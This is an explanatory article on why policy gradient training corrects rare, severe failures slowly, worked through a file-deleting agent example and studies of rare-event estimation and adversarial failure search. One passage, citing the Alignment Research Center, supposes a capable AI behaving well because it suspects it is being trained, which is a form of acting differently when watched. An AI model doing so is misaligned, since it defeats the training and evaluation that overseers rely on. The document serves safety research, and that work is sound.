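# Whether policy gradient training corrects rare, severe failures

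## How whole-episode training works and where rare failures enter

Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which a system acts and learns from the scores it receives. Policy gradient methods are reinforcement learning algorithms that adjust the system's behaviour directly, by raising the probability of actions that scored well. Researchers have used them to make simulated robots walk, to play Atari games, and to train language models to follow instructions and solve mathematical problems. In all these uses the aim is a higher average score. Raising the average does not necessarily remove a failure that happens once in ten thousand attempts but does great damage when it happens.

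A *policy* is the trained system viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, write the probability of a whole output as the product of the probabilities of its tokens. An *episode*, or rollout, is one complete run of the policy on a task, from first input to final score. For an agent that manages files, an episode might consist of forty commands and a closing report to the user. A *grader*, which may be a program, a model or a person, scores the episode, and the total reward is its *return*. The *baseline* is the return expected beforehand, and the *advantage* is the return minus the baseline. An episode with a return of 0.9 and a baseline of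 0.7 has an advantage of +0.2.

### The REINFORCE update

The simplest policy gradient algorithm is REINFORCE, which Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, defined both for single actions and for whole episodes with one score at the end. For a batch of N episodes, the whole-episode gradient is

ĝ = (1/N) Σᵢ (Rᵢ − b) ∇ log π(τᵢ)

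Here τᵢ is the i-th episode, Rᵢ is its return, b is the baseline, and π(τᵢ) is the probability the policy gave to the actions in that episode. The algorithm multiplies ĝ by a small learning rate and adds the result to the policy's parameters.

The last factor, the gradient of the log-probability, is the direction in which changing the parameters would most quickly make these actions more likely in the same situations. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum, each of the agent's forty commands contributes its own term to this gradient. The advantage, Rᵢ − b, sets the sign and size of the step. A positive advantage makes the whole sequence of actions more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. The same advantage multiplies all forty terms, even in an episode where only one command did harm.

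Williams proved that this update, averaged over everything the policy might do, points in the direction that increases the expected return. This holds for any baseline b that does not depend on the actions the policy took. The probabilities of all possible episodes sum to one, so raising some must lower others, and the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over the policy's own samples. Multiplying that gradient by a constant b leaves the average at zero, so the baseline does not change the average update.

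The baseline changes the noise. Stanford's lecture slides *Policy Gradients* give the example of a simulated humanoid that earns reward for forward velocity. In one batch it falls forwards, stumbles forwards, walks and runs. All four returns are positive, so without a baseline the update makes even the fall more likely. Subtracting the average return gives the fall a negative advantage.

Three descendants of REINFORCE are common in the training of language models:

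- Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced PPO, which takes several passes over each batch, removes the incentive to move an action's probability far from its old value in one round, and usually takes its baseline from a second network that estimates the return expected from each point in the episode.
- Leave-one-out REINFORCE (RLOO), which Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, brought to language models, runs the policy several times on the same task and uses the average return of the other attempts as the baseline for each one.
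- GRPO, which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), also groups attempts at the same task, but it subtracts the mean return of the whole group, divides by the group's standard deviation, and retains PPO's limit on changes in probability.

The original GRPO also includes a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of a reference model. Many later projects that train models to reason leave out this penalty, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

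Ahmadian and colleagues found that a basic policy gradient without PPO's additions beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate, a measure of how often a judge prefers one model's output to another's. PPO's clipping affected less than 5% of the loss per batch on average. They attribute these results to pretraining: a pretrained model concentrates its probability on a few tokens at each step, so its updates are less erratic than those of a randomly initialised one. But win rates mostly reflect typical outputs, so they are a poor measure of rare failures, and training seldom samples improbable outputs because the model's probability is so concentrated.

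### Only sampled episodes enter the average

Williams's theorem concerns an average over all possible episodes, which nobody can compute. In practice, as Schulman and colleagues put it, the algorithm uses an empirical average over a finite batch of samples. The substitution hardly matters for common behaviour, but it does for rare behaviour. In the full average, an episode with a one-in-a-million failure contributes a little to every update. When a real batch contains no such episode, no term in the sum pushes against the failure, however large its penalty. A score of −10 and a score of −10 million for the failure then produce the same update, because no episode received either.

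Training on such a batch can still change the probability of the failure, because the same parameters govern common and rare behaviour. The change is a side effect of learning from ordinary episodes, not a response to the harm. For example, an agent that learns to check every path before running a command may delete fewer files by mistake, while one that learns to finish quickly by clearing out folders may delete more.

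A sampled failure contributes to only one or a few updates. REINFORCE is on-policy, meaning that each update uses only data from the current policy, so it must collect new episodes after every update. PPO reuses a batch for a few passes and then discards it. If an update makes the failure less likely, the next one will take longer to appear, so correction slows as the failure grows rarer.

The *failure rate*, p, is the probability that an episode contains a given failure, under a stated distribution of inputs. The *severity*, D, is how much lower the return is when the failure occurs. D measures harm only as the reward function scores it, and the actual harm may be much larger. For example, if a grader gives 0 to every unsuccessful task, wiping an archive scores the same as misspelling a file name.

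Consider an agent that deletes a user's files in 1 of 10,000 episodes, so p is 0.0001. Its developers train it for 1,000 updates, each on 1,024 episodes (8 attempts at each of 128 tasks), for a total of 1,024,000 episodes. This batch size is realistic, since *DeepSeekMath* reports a training batch size of 1,024, with 64 outputs per question and a single update after each round of sampling. Suppose a deletion lowers an episode's return by D = 10, on a scale where a completed task earns 1. The failure then lowers the average return by p × D, or 0.001. A developer who watches only the average return will have trouble telling this agent from one that never deletes anything.

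At a million episodes a day, the agent would delete files in about 100 of them, enough for users to notice. The rate may also rise after release. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) stresses that a failure's rarity depends on the inputs, so deliberate attacks or an accidental change in the inputs can make it far more common than it was in training.

### Rare outputs and rare inputs

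A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 can come from a rare output or a rare input. In the first case, every task carries the same small risk. The agent nearly always writes the correct path in its clean-up command, but once in 10,000 episodes it samples a wrong one. In the second case, 9,999 tasks in 10,000 are safe, but the remaining one has an unusual feature, such as a space at a particular point in a folder name, that leads the agent to delete the parent folder almost every time.

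Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* and show how much can go unnoticed on the output side. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests from a safety benchmark, with no trick wording to get round that training. First they took one answer per request, choosing the most probable token at each step. Then they drew 10,000 random answers per request and counted the requests that produced at least one harmful answer, as judged by a trained classifier.

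| Model | Harmful in a single answer | Harmful at least once in 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The counts in the right-hand column depend heavily on how accurate the classifier is at very low rates. A classifier that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would, through false alarms alone, mark about 63% of requests as harmful at least once. The low figures for Phi-4 and Olmo-3-7B show that false alarms cannot have been that frequent across all the models. All five models are small, but the results still strongly support the basic finding that an input that looks safe after one answer, or after eight, may have a harmful one among its possible answers.

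Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study outputs that are rare because the inputs that produce them are rare. Their small models always give the most probable token, so the same input always yields the same output. The only randomness is in which input is drawn, and the task is to estimate the probability that an input from a formally specified distribution produces the bad output.

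Whether repeated attempts help expose a failure during training depends on whether the risk lies in the output or the input. If it lies in the output, a deletion will usually appear as one bad attempt alongside seven normal ones at the same task, and more attempts at any task add chances to catch it. When the input is the source of the risk, all eight attempts tend to fail together, but only on the rare occasions when the unusual task comes up. If the training set contains no folder name that triggers the failure, even a thousand attempts at every task will not produce it.

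Many real failures probably fall in between. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, with no adversarial intent, could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A task with ordinary content can therefore carry a risk far above average because of how the user phrased it.

### When one failure is too many

A remaining failure matters less if people can wait until it happens to correct it. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, uses roughly this distinction to divide the alignment problem. He calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions, and only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. Developers can then keep training on the decisions that arise in practice. When the inputs change, the system may do badly for a while, but developers can retrain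 it before the losses become large.

Christiano states this formally. Let T be the number of decisions, ρ the most utility a single decision can lose, and k the delay, in decisions, before training can use the outcome. The goal is for the system's total utility to be at most on the order of ρk√T below a well-aligned system's. A hundredfold increase in T raises this limit only tenfold, so the permitted shortfall per decision shrinks as T grows. Gradient descent is known to meet this kind of limit when the loss function is convex (bowl-shaped). Christiano gives a heuristic argument for expecting similar behaviour from neural networks, whose loss functions are not convex.

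The product ρk is the damage the system can do before retraining takes effect. If the file agent runs a million episodes a day and its developers retrain it weekly, about 700 users lose files before the first correction. If those users have hourly backups, the loss is a nuisance and the setting is low-stakes. If one of them is a hospital with a single copy of its records, ρ is so large that the guarantee is worthless. Even where the guarantee holds, it only limits the total loss, so a rare deletion that does little harm can persist for a long time without exceeding the limit.

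Christiano had already proposed a different formulation for the other setting in 2016, called learning with catastrophes. A catastrophe is an event so bad that we are unwilling to let it happen even once. The system's performance is measured by the probability of a catastrophe and by the reward it earns if none occurs. During training, the developers can consult an oracle, in practice perhaps a human reviewer, that judges whether the record of an episode is catastrophic. A record counts as catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible. The oracle can also judge invented records, so training can cover disasters that have never happened. In one version of the problem, only catastrophes after training count. That version fits the file agent well if it trains on disposable copies of a file system.

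The formulation assumes that some policy avoids catastrophe whatever the environment does. One early reader pointed out that this is a strong assumption, because if the oracle judges only outcomes, an environment can produce a bad one regardless of what the agent does. The oracle therefore has to judge the agent's decisions as well.

Christiano's basic procedure assumes unlimited access to the oracle. Before each real episode, it searches every possible environment for one in which the agent causes a catastrophe, adds a record of that catastrophe to the training data with a reward of −1, and repeats until the search finds nothing. The deletion therefore enters training however unlikely it is under the policy. An exhaustive search takes exponential time, so Christiano suggested replacing it with an adversary trained to find catastrophic cases, a form of red-teaming. He did not think this could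 work on its own, since it protects only against failures that the adversary is good enough to find.

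## Estimating how often the failure will be sampled

The first step is to count how many failures a training run is likely to contain. An episode avoids the failure with probability 1 − p. If n episodes are independent and p stays fixed, the chance that all of them avoid it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

For small p, the probability of sampling no failures is close to e^(−np), where np is the expected number of failures. A failure with an expected count of 1 is therefore missing from the sample about 37% of the time.

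The file agent deletes files in 1 of 10,000 episodes, and its training run has 1,000 updates of 1,024 episodes each. If that rate stays constant, the run contains about 102 deletions. Each update contains 0.1 deletions on average, so about 90% of updates contain none. If the rate were one in a million, the run would contain about one deletion on average, with a 36% chance of none. The table compares these figures with a deployment of ten million episodes a day.

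| Failure rate | Expected failures in the training run | Updates with no failure | Chance of no failure in the whole run | Expected failures per day of deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 102 | 90% | almost 0 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 99% | 0.004% | 100 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 | 99.9% | 36% | 10 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 99.99% | 90% | 1 |

If the failure rate were one in ten million, nine out of ten training runs would never sample the failure, but users would encounter it about once a day.

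The same formula shows how high the failure rate could be even when a test finds no failures. If a developer runs n test episodes and sees no failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which a test of that length would have a 5% chance of showing none, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 1,024,000 episodes without a failure, the bound is about 2.9 in a million, or 29 deletions a day at ten million episodes a day. Lowering the bound to one deletion a day would take 30 million episodes without a failure. The rule applies to a fixed policy, so a training run without failures gives no such bound for the final policy, which produced only the last few batches.

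These figures also treat all episodes as independent, which is reasonable if every task carries the same small risk. If the deletions come from a rare kind of folder name, the eight attempts at each task tend to fail together, so the chance of sampling the failure depends mainly on the number of tasks, which is 128 per update. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the run still contains about 102 deletions on average, but they come from about 13 tasks, and nearly 99% of updates contain none. At one in a million, the chance of never sampling the failure rises from 36% to 88%. Reusing the same tasks further reduces the number of independent draws.

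The count also depends on what the developer calls a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate by the number of queries, as the table does, and repeats the calculation under three definitions. The narrowest counts only harmful answers, the next adds failures to refuse, and the broadest adds gibberish. The file agent's developer would have to decide whether moving a file to the recycle bin counts as deleting it.

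### Why the rate differs between training and deployment

The table uses one failure rate for both training and deployment, but the two can differ greatly. Suppose the troublesome folder name appears in one in a million training tasks and one in 10,000 customer tasks. There is then about a 12% chance that it appears at all during training, while the deployed agent deletes files about 1,000 times a day. A developer therefore needs to estimate both the rate on training inputs, which determines how often training can penalise the failure, and the rate on deployment inputs, which determines the harm.

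Past usage is an imperfect guide to the second rate because adversaries adapt their queries to the model and users take it into new settings (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*). Wording also matters. In one case from Angell and colleagues, the riskiest of 25 ordinary rewordings of a harmful request raised Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of a harmful answer from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. The low figure is uncertain because it rests on only 1,000 samples from a modified model, but direct sampling confirmed that the riskiest rewordings produce harmful answers quickly.

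The policy may also act differently in training than in use. Some training algorithms add randomness to encourage exploration, which can make failures more common in training. Failures can also be rarer in training if a capable system behaves well because it suspects that it is being trained. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that such a system would probably mistake training for real use occasionally. It would therefore cause catastrophes in training more often than a harmless system would, though perhaps still too rarely for anyone to sample one.

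### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

One way to find rare failures with fewer episodes is to study earlier versions of the agent, which fail more often. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tried this on two simulated tasks in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*. In one, a humanoid earned reward for standing and failed if it fell. In the other, an agent drove a car round randomly generated tracks and failed if it hit a wall.

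After about 300,000 training episodes, the median humanoid fell once in about 110,000 episodes. Random testing for as long as the whole training run would have had about a 7% chance of finding no falls.

Uesato and colleagues recorded the starting position of each training episode, the stage of training and whether the agent failed. They then trained a neural network to predict the probability of failure from the starting position and the stage of training. To find a failure in the finished agent, they drew a large batch of starting positions, ran the agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this with new batches until the agent failed.

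| Task | Median episodes to find a failure, random testing | Median episodes to find a failure, with the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 |

For the humanoid, this cut the expected search time from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. The search works as long as the predictor ranks the starting positions well, even if its predicted probabilities are far too high.

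To estimate the failure rate, Uesato and colleagues ran risky starting positions more often than they would normally occur and gave each resulting failure a correspondingly smaller weight. This method, importance sampling, can also be used for training. On the humanoid, it took 15,000 episodes to estimate the rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence, while random testing took 510,000. The reduction is smaller than in the search for a single failure because an estimate has to cover every kind of failure, while a search can stop at the easiest one to find.

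The method assumes that weak and strong agents fail in related ways. An early version of the file agent may mistype the same unusual folder names as the final version, but more often. But if the agent learns a bulk-delete command late in training, its earlier versions provide no examples of mistakes with that command.

A simpler test in the same study shows why the assumption matters. Uesato and colleagues reran the finished agents from starting positions that had led to failures during training, which often found a failure faster than random testing did. But one humanoid no longer fell from any of those positions and still fell from others, so training had corrected the failures it sampled but not all of them.

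### Extrapolating from the most failure-prone queries

Jones and colleagues forecast language model failures that are too rare to appear in an evaluation. They start from the *elicitation probability* of a query, the probability that one answer to that query shows the unwanted behaviour.

The forecast uses the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. Each probability q becomes a score, ψ = −log(−log q), which rises with q. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, gives reasons to expect that for high scores

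log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to rarer queries.

Suppose the riskiest task in 100 makes the file agent delete files with probability 1 in 100 million, and the riskiest in 1,000 does so with probability 1 in 10,000. The logarithm of the probability has halved. If the line continues, the logarithm halves again with every further tenfold increase in the number of tasks. The probability is then 1 in 100 for the riskiest task in 10,000 and 1 in 10 for the riskiest in 100,000. In this example, most of the overall failure rate comes from tasks that an evaluation of 1,000 would probably not include.

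To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated queries asking for instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most experiments they measured the probability of one particular harmful answer, because computing it takes only a single pass through the model. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large.

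They also forecast the chance that at least one of many queries would produce the harmful answer. With 1,000 evaluation queries, the average error was 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 20. With an error that large in the file agent's failure rate, a training run forecast to have ten deletions could have 200, or none. They tested deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the evaluation and assumed that the queries in both came from the same distribution.

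A later test on real user prompts gave worse results. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied the forecast to toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots. The unwanted behaviour was starting the answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude.

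Their analysis attributes some errors to random noise, which usually makes the forecast too high, and others to two features of the model and its inputs. First, the highest scores may rise faster than a straight line. Second, deployment may include a rare kind of input that the evaluation lacks, in which case the line describes only the common inputs. The file agent's unusual folder name is one of these rare inputs, and no extrapolation from ordinary folder names would reveal it.

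Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model to make the forecast more accurate. This cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments. But a model can become easier to forecast by becoming more dangerous. In one experiment without safeguards against this, the forecast improved while the highest probability of revealing a secret password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5.

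Extrapolation also needs accurate elicitation probabilities, which take many samples to estimate directly. To reduce the number of samples, Angell and colleagues make an unsafe version of the model by shifting its internal activations along a direction that separates harmful from harmless examples. They then sample answers from the altered model and weight each answer by how probable it is under the original. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. However, their comparison with 10,000 ordinary samples left out queries that produced no harmful answer in those samples, so it provides little evidence about accuracy at much lower rates. The method also requires access to the model's weights.

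### Estimating a rate without finding a failure

The methods so far depend on finding failures or on measuring how close particular queries come to one. The Alignment Research Center is looking for methods that work even when nobody can find an input that triggers the failure. In its post's example, a catastrophe requires 20 internal features to be active at once, and each is active independently on 1% of inputs, so the probability of catastrophe is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. Sampling could not measure such a low rate, but it could be estimated from knowledge of the network's structure. The figure depends heavily on the assumption of independence, since features that tend to occur together would make the catastrophe far more likely.

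Wu and Hilton at the Center tested this idea on language models with one, two and four layers. They chose output tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, which they measured by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs.

Two of their methods searched for inputs that produced the rare token and used importance weights to correct for the search. Another split the model's final activations into two uncorrelated parts, treated the parts as independent, and recombined them across inputs, which turned 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, but the searches were more accurate overall. In its post, the Center likewise acknowledges that its structural methods had not yet beaten importance sampling.

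That ranking depends on how the estimates are scored. Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer would not know. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* compares the methods on the same models without that adjustment. The searches often found no triggering input for the rarest tokens, so they estimated zero. Recombining activations avoided zeros but overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens.

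The same paper introduces a method that estimates the probability of a rare event by breaking it into a series of more common ones. If one in ten samples passes the first threshold, and one in ten of those passes the next, an event that requires passing five thresholds has a probability of 1 in 100,000. Applied to the model's activations, the method gave estimates that were closer to the true values on average, but with more scatter and some severe underestimates. Recombination still scored better on a metric that penalised underestimates heavily. Overestimating is usually the safer error for a developer deciding whether a failure is too rare to worry about.

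These results come from very small models and single output tokens. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), the Alignment Research Center reports an estimation method that needs no samples and beats random sampling, but the networks were simple and untrained, with random weights.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used successive thresholds on much larger systems, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They needed only the models' answers and as few as 200 evaluations. They studied excessively long answers in both models, and repetitive ones in ten models with public weights. They drew prompts from an artificial distribution, using another model to turn random numbers into tokens. The estimates varied substantially with the choice of distribution, and Eshra and colleagues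 warn against reading them as rates in deployment.

Successive thresholds also require a failure that comes in degrees. Answer length does, so each threshold can be a longer answer. A file deletion either happens or does not, so the developer would have to invent a scale, such as how many files outside the task's folder a command could affect. If the agent can delete an archive without first making smaller mistakes, that scale will not help the search find the failure.

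## Calculating what the updates do to the failure's probability

The counts so far are for a fixed failure rate, but each time training samples a deletion and penalises it, the next one should become less likely. How quickly this happens depends on the failure rate, and we can see why using a policy with a single parameter.

### A policy with one parameter

Suppose the file agent makes only one choice per episode: it deletes the user's files or it does not. A parameter θ sets the probability of deletion through the softmax function, which language models use to turn scores for possible tokens into probabilities. With two actions, the softmax reduces to

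p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

When θ is 0, the probability of deletion is 1 in 2. It falls to 1 in 100 at θ = −4.6, 1 in 10,000 at −9.2, and 1 in a million at −13.8.

If a safe episode earns R and a deletion earns R − D, the expected return is R − Dp. A small change in θ changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, so the gradient of the expected return is

−D · p(1 − p)

REINFORCE gets the same average by sampling. With the expected return as the baseline, a deletion has an advantage of −D(1 − p) and a log-probability gradient of 1 − p. A safe episode has a small positive advantage, Dp, and a gradient of −p. The products of advantage and gradient, weighted by how often each outcome occurs, sum to −Dp(1 − p), nearly all of it from the deletions. *VICO* (2026) derives the same factor, p(1 − p), for any pass-or-fail reward. The learning signal is strongest when half the attempts pass and approaches zero as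 the pass rate approaches 100%.

Let η be the learning rate and t the number of updates. On average, each update lowers θ by ηDp(1 − p), which lowers p by p(1 − p) times that amount. For small p, with c standing for ηD,

dp/dt = −c · p²

and therefore

1/p(t) = 1/p(0) + c · t

The average number of episodes between failures, 1/p, grows at a constant speed.

The expected decrease in p is proportional to p² for two reasons. Deletions appear in the training samples at a rate proportional to p, and each one lowers θ by a roughly fixed amount, which reduces a small p by a roughly fixed percentage. As the failure becomes rarer, training therefore corrects it less often, and each correction subtracts less from p.

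Suppose the learning rate is 0.1 and D = 10, so c = 1. In a batch of 1,024 episodes, each sampled deletion then cuts the failure rate by about 0.1% of its current value. Halving the rate takes about 710 sampled deletions whether it starts at 1 in 100 or one in a million, but sampling that many takes about 10,000 times as many episodes at the lower starting rate.

| Failure rate | Average deletions per update | Updates needed to halve the rate | Episodes needed to halve the rate |
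|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 100 | 102,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 10,000 | 10 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.001 | 1 million | 1 billion |

Each halving of the failure's probability takes twice as many updates as the one before. Going from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 takes 9,900 updates, and going from there to 1 in a million takes 990,000. The file agent's run of 1,000 updates lowers the probability only from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 11,000. After that run, which includes about 100 penalised deletions, the agent still deletes files about 900 times a day at ten million episodes a day.

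The value of c is arbitrary here. In a real network it also depends on how strongly the parameters affect the deletion. A larger c would shorten every wait in the table by the same factor, so the hundredfold ratio would stay the same.

### Why better gradients do not remove the slowdown

The slowdown would remain even if a developer could calculate every gradient exactly. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) studies policies with a separate parameter for each action in each situation. It proves that the gap between the policy's expected return and the best possible return is at most a constant divided by the number of updates (O(1/t)).

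The one-parameter policy behaves the same way. After many updates, p is close to 1/(ct), so the gap, Dp, is close to 1/(ηt). A failure ten times as severe ends up ten times as rare, so it lowers the average reward by the same amount.

Mei and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a learning rate of at most 1, the gap in a single-situation problem is eventually at least Δ²/(6t), where Δ is the difference in reward between the best and second-best actions. A developer who wants faster progress therefore has to change the algorithm or its objective.

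They analysed one such change, entropy regularisation, which adds a bonus for keeping actions random. Training then converges exponentially fast, but to a policy that still gives every action some probability. With two actions, D = 10 and an entropy weight of 1, the failure rate settles at about 1 in 22,000. If the failure were already rarer than that, training would make it more common. A smaller weight steeply lowers the final failure rate, but the guaranteed speed of convergence also depends on the probability of the least likely action, which for the file agent is the deletion.

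The calculation changes when the failure comes from a rare input. Let q be the share of tasks with the troublesome folder name and f the probability of deletion on those tasks, so that p = qf. In the gradient formula that Mei and colleagues use, the frequency of a situation multiplies the update for that situation. If the folder name has its own parameter, the result is

dp/dt = −c · p²(1 − f)²

The extra factor hardly matters when f is small, but when f is 0.99 it makes learning 10,000 times slower, because the agent almost never tries the safe action and training rarely has a chance to reinforce it. With c = 1 and q at 1 in 10,000, reducing f from 0.99 to 0.5 takes about 1.1 million updates.

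A low probability for the best action can cause even longer delays. The survey *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) describes problems in which, for this reason, softmax policy gradient takes exponential time to make substantial progress.

Mei and colleagues give an example with three actions worth 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. The policy initially chooses the worst action 94% of the time. If the best action starts at 5% and the second best at 1%, the policy is close to optimal after 100 updates. If those two probabilities are swapped, it takes more than 7,000 updates, because the policy first moves to the second-best action and is slow to leave it. A file agent could likewise learn to move a folder to the wrong place instead of deleting it, and then take much longer to learn to leave it alone.

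The convergence proof assumes that training can start in every situation. If training never visits a situation, the gradient for that situation is zero, and the policy can keep taking the wrong action there indefinitely.

### How noisy the correction is

The p² law describes the average update, but individual updates can differ greatly from that average. *Drowning in Routine* (2026) defines the signal-to-noise ratio of an update to one parameter as the size of its average divided by its standard deviation. It cites a 2008 study by Roberts and Tedrake, who found that a closely related ratio tracks how well policy gradient methods learn from a fixed number of trials.

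For the one-parameter policy, the ratio follows from the number of deletions in a batch. Call that number K. Safe episodes contribute almost nothing when p is small, so the update to θ is close to −ηDK/N. K has an average of Np and a standard deviation of about √(Np). The factor ηD/N appears in both the average update and its standard deviation, so it cancels:

signal-to-noise ratio ≈ Np / √(Np) = √(Np)

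For the file agent, the ratio is √(1,024 × 0.0001) = 0.32, so the random variation is about three times the average correction. About nine updates in ten contain no deletion, and a typical update with a deletion makes a correction ten times the average. Raising the ratio to 1 would take 10,000 episodes per update, and raising it to 10 would take a million.

The noise partly averages out over a run. If the failure rate stays roughly constant over M updates, the ratio for their total is √(MNp). This is about 10 for the file agent's 1,000 updates, so the run as a whole makes a small but fairly reliable correction. With a failure rate of one in a million, the ratio is only about 1, and the amount of correction depends largely on luck.

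*SPEED-RL* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from a search for the most useful training problems for language models. It defines the ratio as the squared length of the average gradient divided by the gradient's variance. For a task with pass rate P and N attempts, it gives an upper bound of 4N·P(1 − P) on this ratio when P is under a quarter or over three quarters. The square root of that bound is about 2√(Np) for a rare failure, twice the estimate above. Since September 2025, the preprint has carried a notice that it contains an issue under investigation, so the direct calculation is better support for √(Np).

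They also use the ratio in a standard guarantee that an update will improve the expected return on average. For the step size they consider, the guarantee requires the squared ratio to be above 1, and the file agent's squared ratio is 0.1. A smaller step can restore the guarantee but also slows the correction.

In the one-parameter policy, the noise grows relative to the signal as training succeeds. Han and Yang (2026), in *Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator*, found a similar pattern in control problems. The variance of the REINFORCE gradient, divided by the square of its average, usually rose as the policy approached an optimum. Gradient descent could reach nearly deterministic policies with exact gradients, but often failed to converge with sampled ones. The cause was different in these problems, where the policies added random variation to continuous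 actions and the gradient became noisier as that variation shrank.

For a real network, √(Np) is a rough upper limit on the ratio, because ordinary episodes also differ in return and their updates disturb the parameters that control deletion. Suppose the agent completes 70% of its tasks, earning 1 for each, and that, per unit of advantage, an ordinary episode affects those parameters as strongly as a deletion does. The ratio then falls from 0.32 to about 0.07. Greater severity would make the deletion stand out more from this variation, but it could not raise the ratio above 0.32.

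### What a larger penalty changes

Severity determines how far the policy moves when training samples a failure, but it doesn't affect how long training takes to sample the first one.

If D were 10,000 instead of 10, a single deletion in a batch would cut the failure rate by about 62% rather than 0.1%. The first deletion would still take about ten updates to appear, but the second would take about 26 more and the third about 70 more. A typical run of 1,000 updates would include only about five deletions and end with a failure rate near one in a million.

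In this small model, a severe penalty can greatly reduce the failure rate with very few samples. But if the failure rate started at one in a million, 36% of runs would never sample a deletion, and a penalty of any size would make no difference in those runs.

The large jumps are less useful in real training. Many algorithms rescale or limit a severe penalty before updating the parameters. A network also has no parameter that controls only deletion, so a jump large enough to remove 62% of the failures could disrupt much of the agent's ordinary behaviour.

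### An experiment with rare rewards

*Policy Search with Rare Significant Events* (Ecoffet, André and colleagues, 2021) varied the frequency of important events and compared PPO with CMA-ES, an evolution strategy. CMA-ES generates a group of slightly different policies, scores each on a whole episode, and shifts its next group towards the best performers, without calculating a gradient.

The agent had to choose a partner for a joint task. At each step it met a potential partner, decided how much to invest, and accepted or refused. Some partners never cooperated, so meeting one always earned zero. The researchers varied the probability of meeting a cooperative partner from 1.0 to 0.1. An episode ended when two agents agreed to cooperate, and the best possible return was 50.

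Each method had 24 runs at each probability, and each run lasted 200,000 episodes. PPO used either a small network or a much larger one.

| Method | Median return when every partner was cooperative | Average return when 1 in 10 was cooperative |
|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 47.6 | 46.2 |
| PPO, large network | 47.0 | 35.7 |
| PPO, small network | 45.6 | 24.9 |

PPO computed its updates from batches of 4,000 steps. When only 1 partner in 10 was cooperative, each batch contained about a tenth as many useful meetings, and Ecoffet and colleagues attribute the poorer results to this lack of gradient information. The small network often ended up accepting almost any partner. A search over learning rates and other settings did not fix the problem.

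This supports the idea that diluting important events harms policy gradient training, but the rare events were opportunities for reward, not failures. The environment also fixed how often they occurred. A rare failure is harder to correct in this respect, because successful training makes further examples rarer.

The experiment also doesn't show that an evolution strategy would remove a one-in-10,000 deletion. When cooperative partners were rarer, the researchers lengthened the episodes so that an agent that kept refusing could still expect to meet 100 of them. CMA-ES therefore had roughly the same information for scoring each policy, however rare those partners were. If it tested 14 versions of the file agent on one ordinary episode each, those episodes would almost never include a deletion either.

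### Learning about the failure from other episodes

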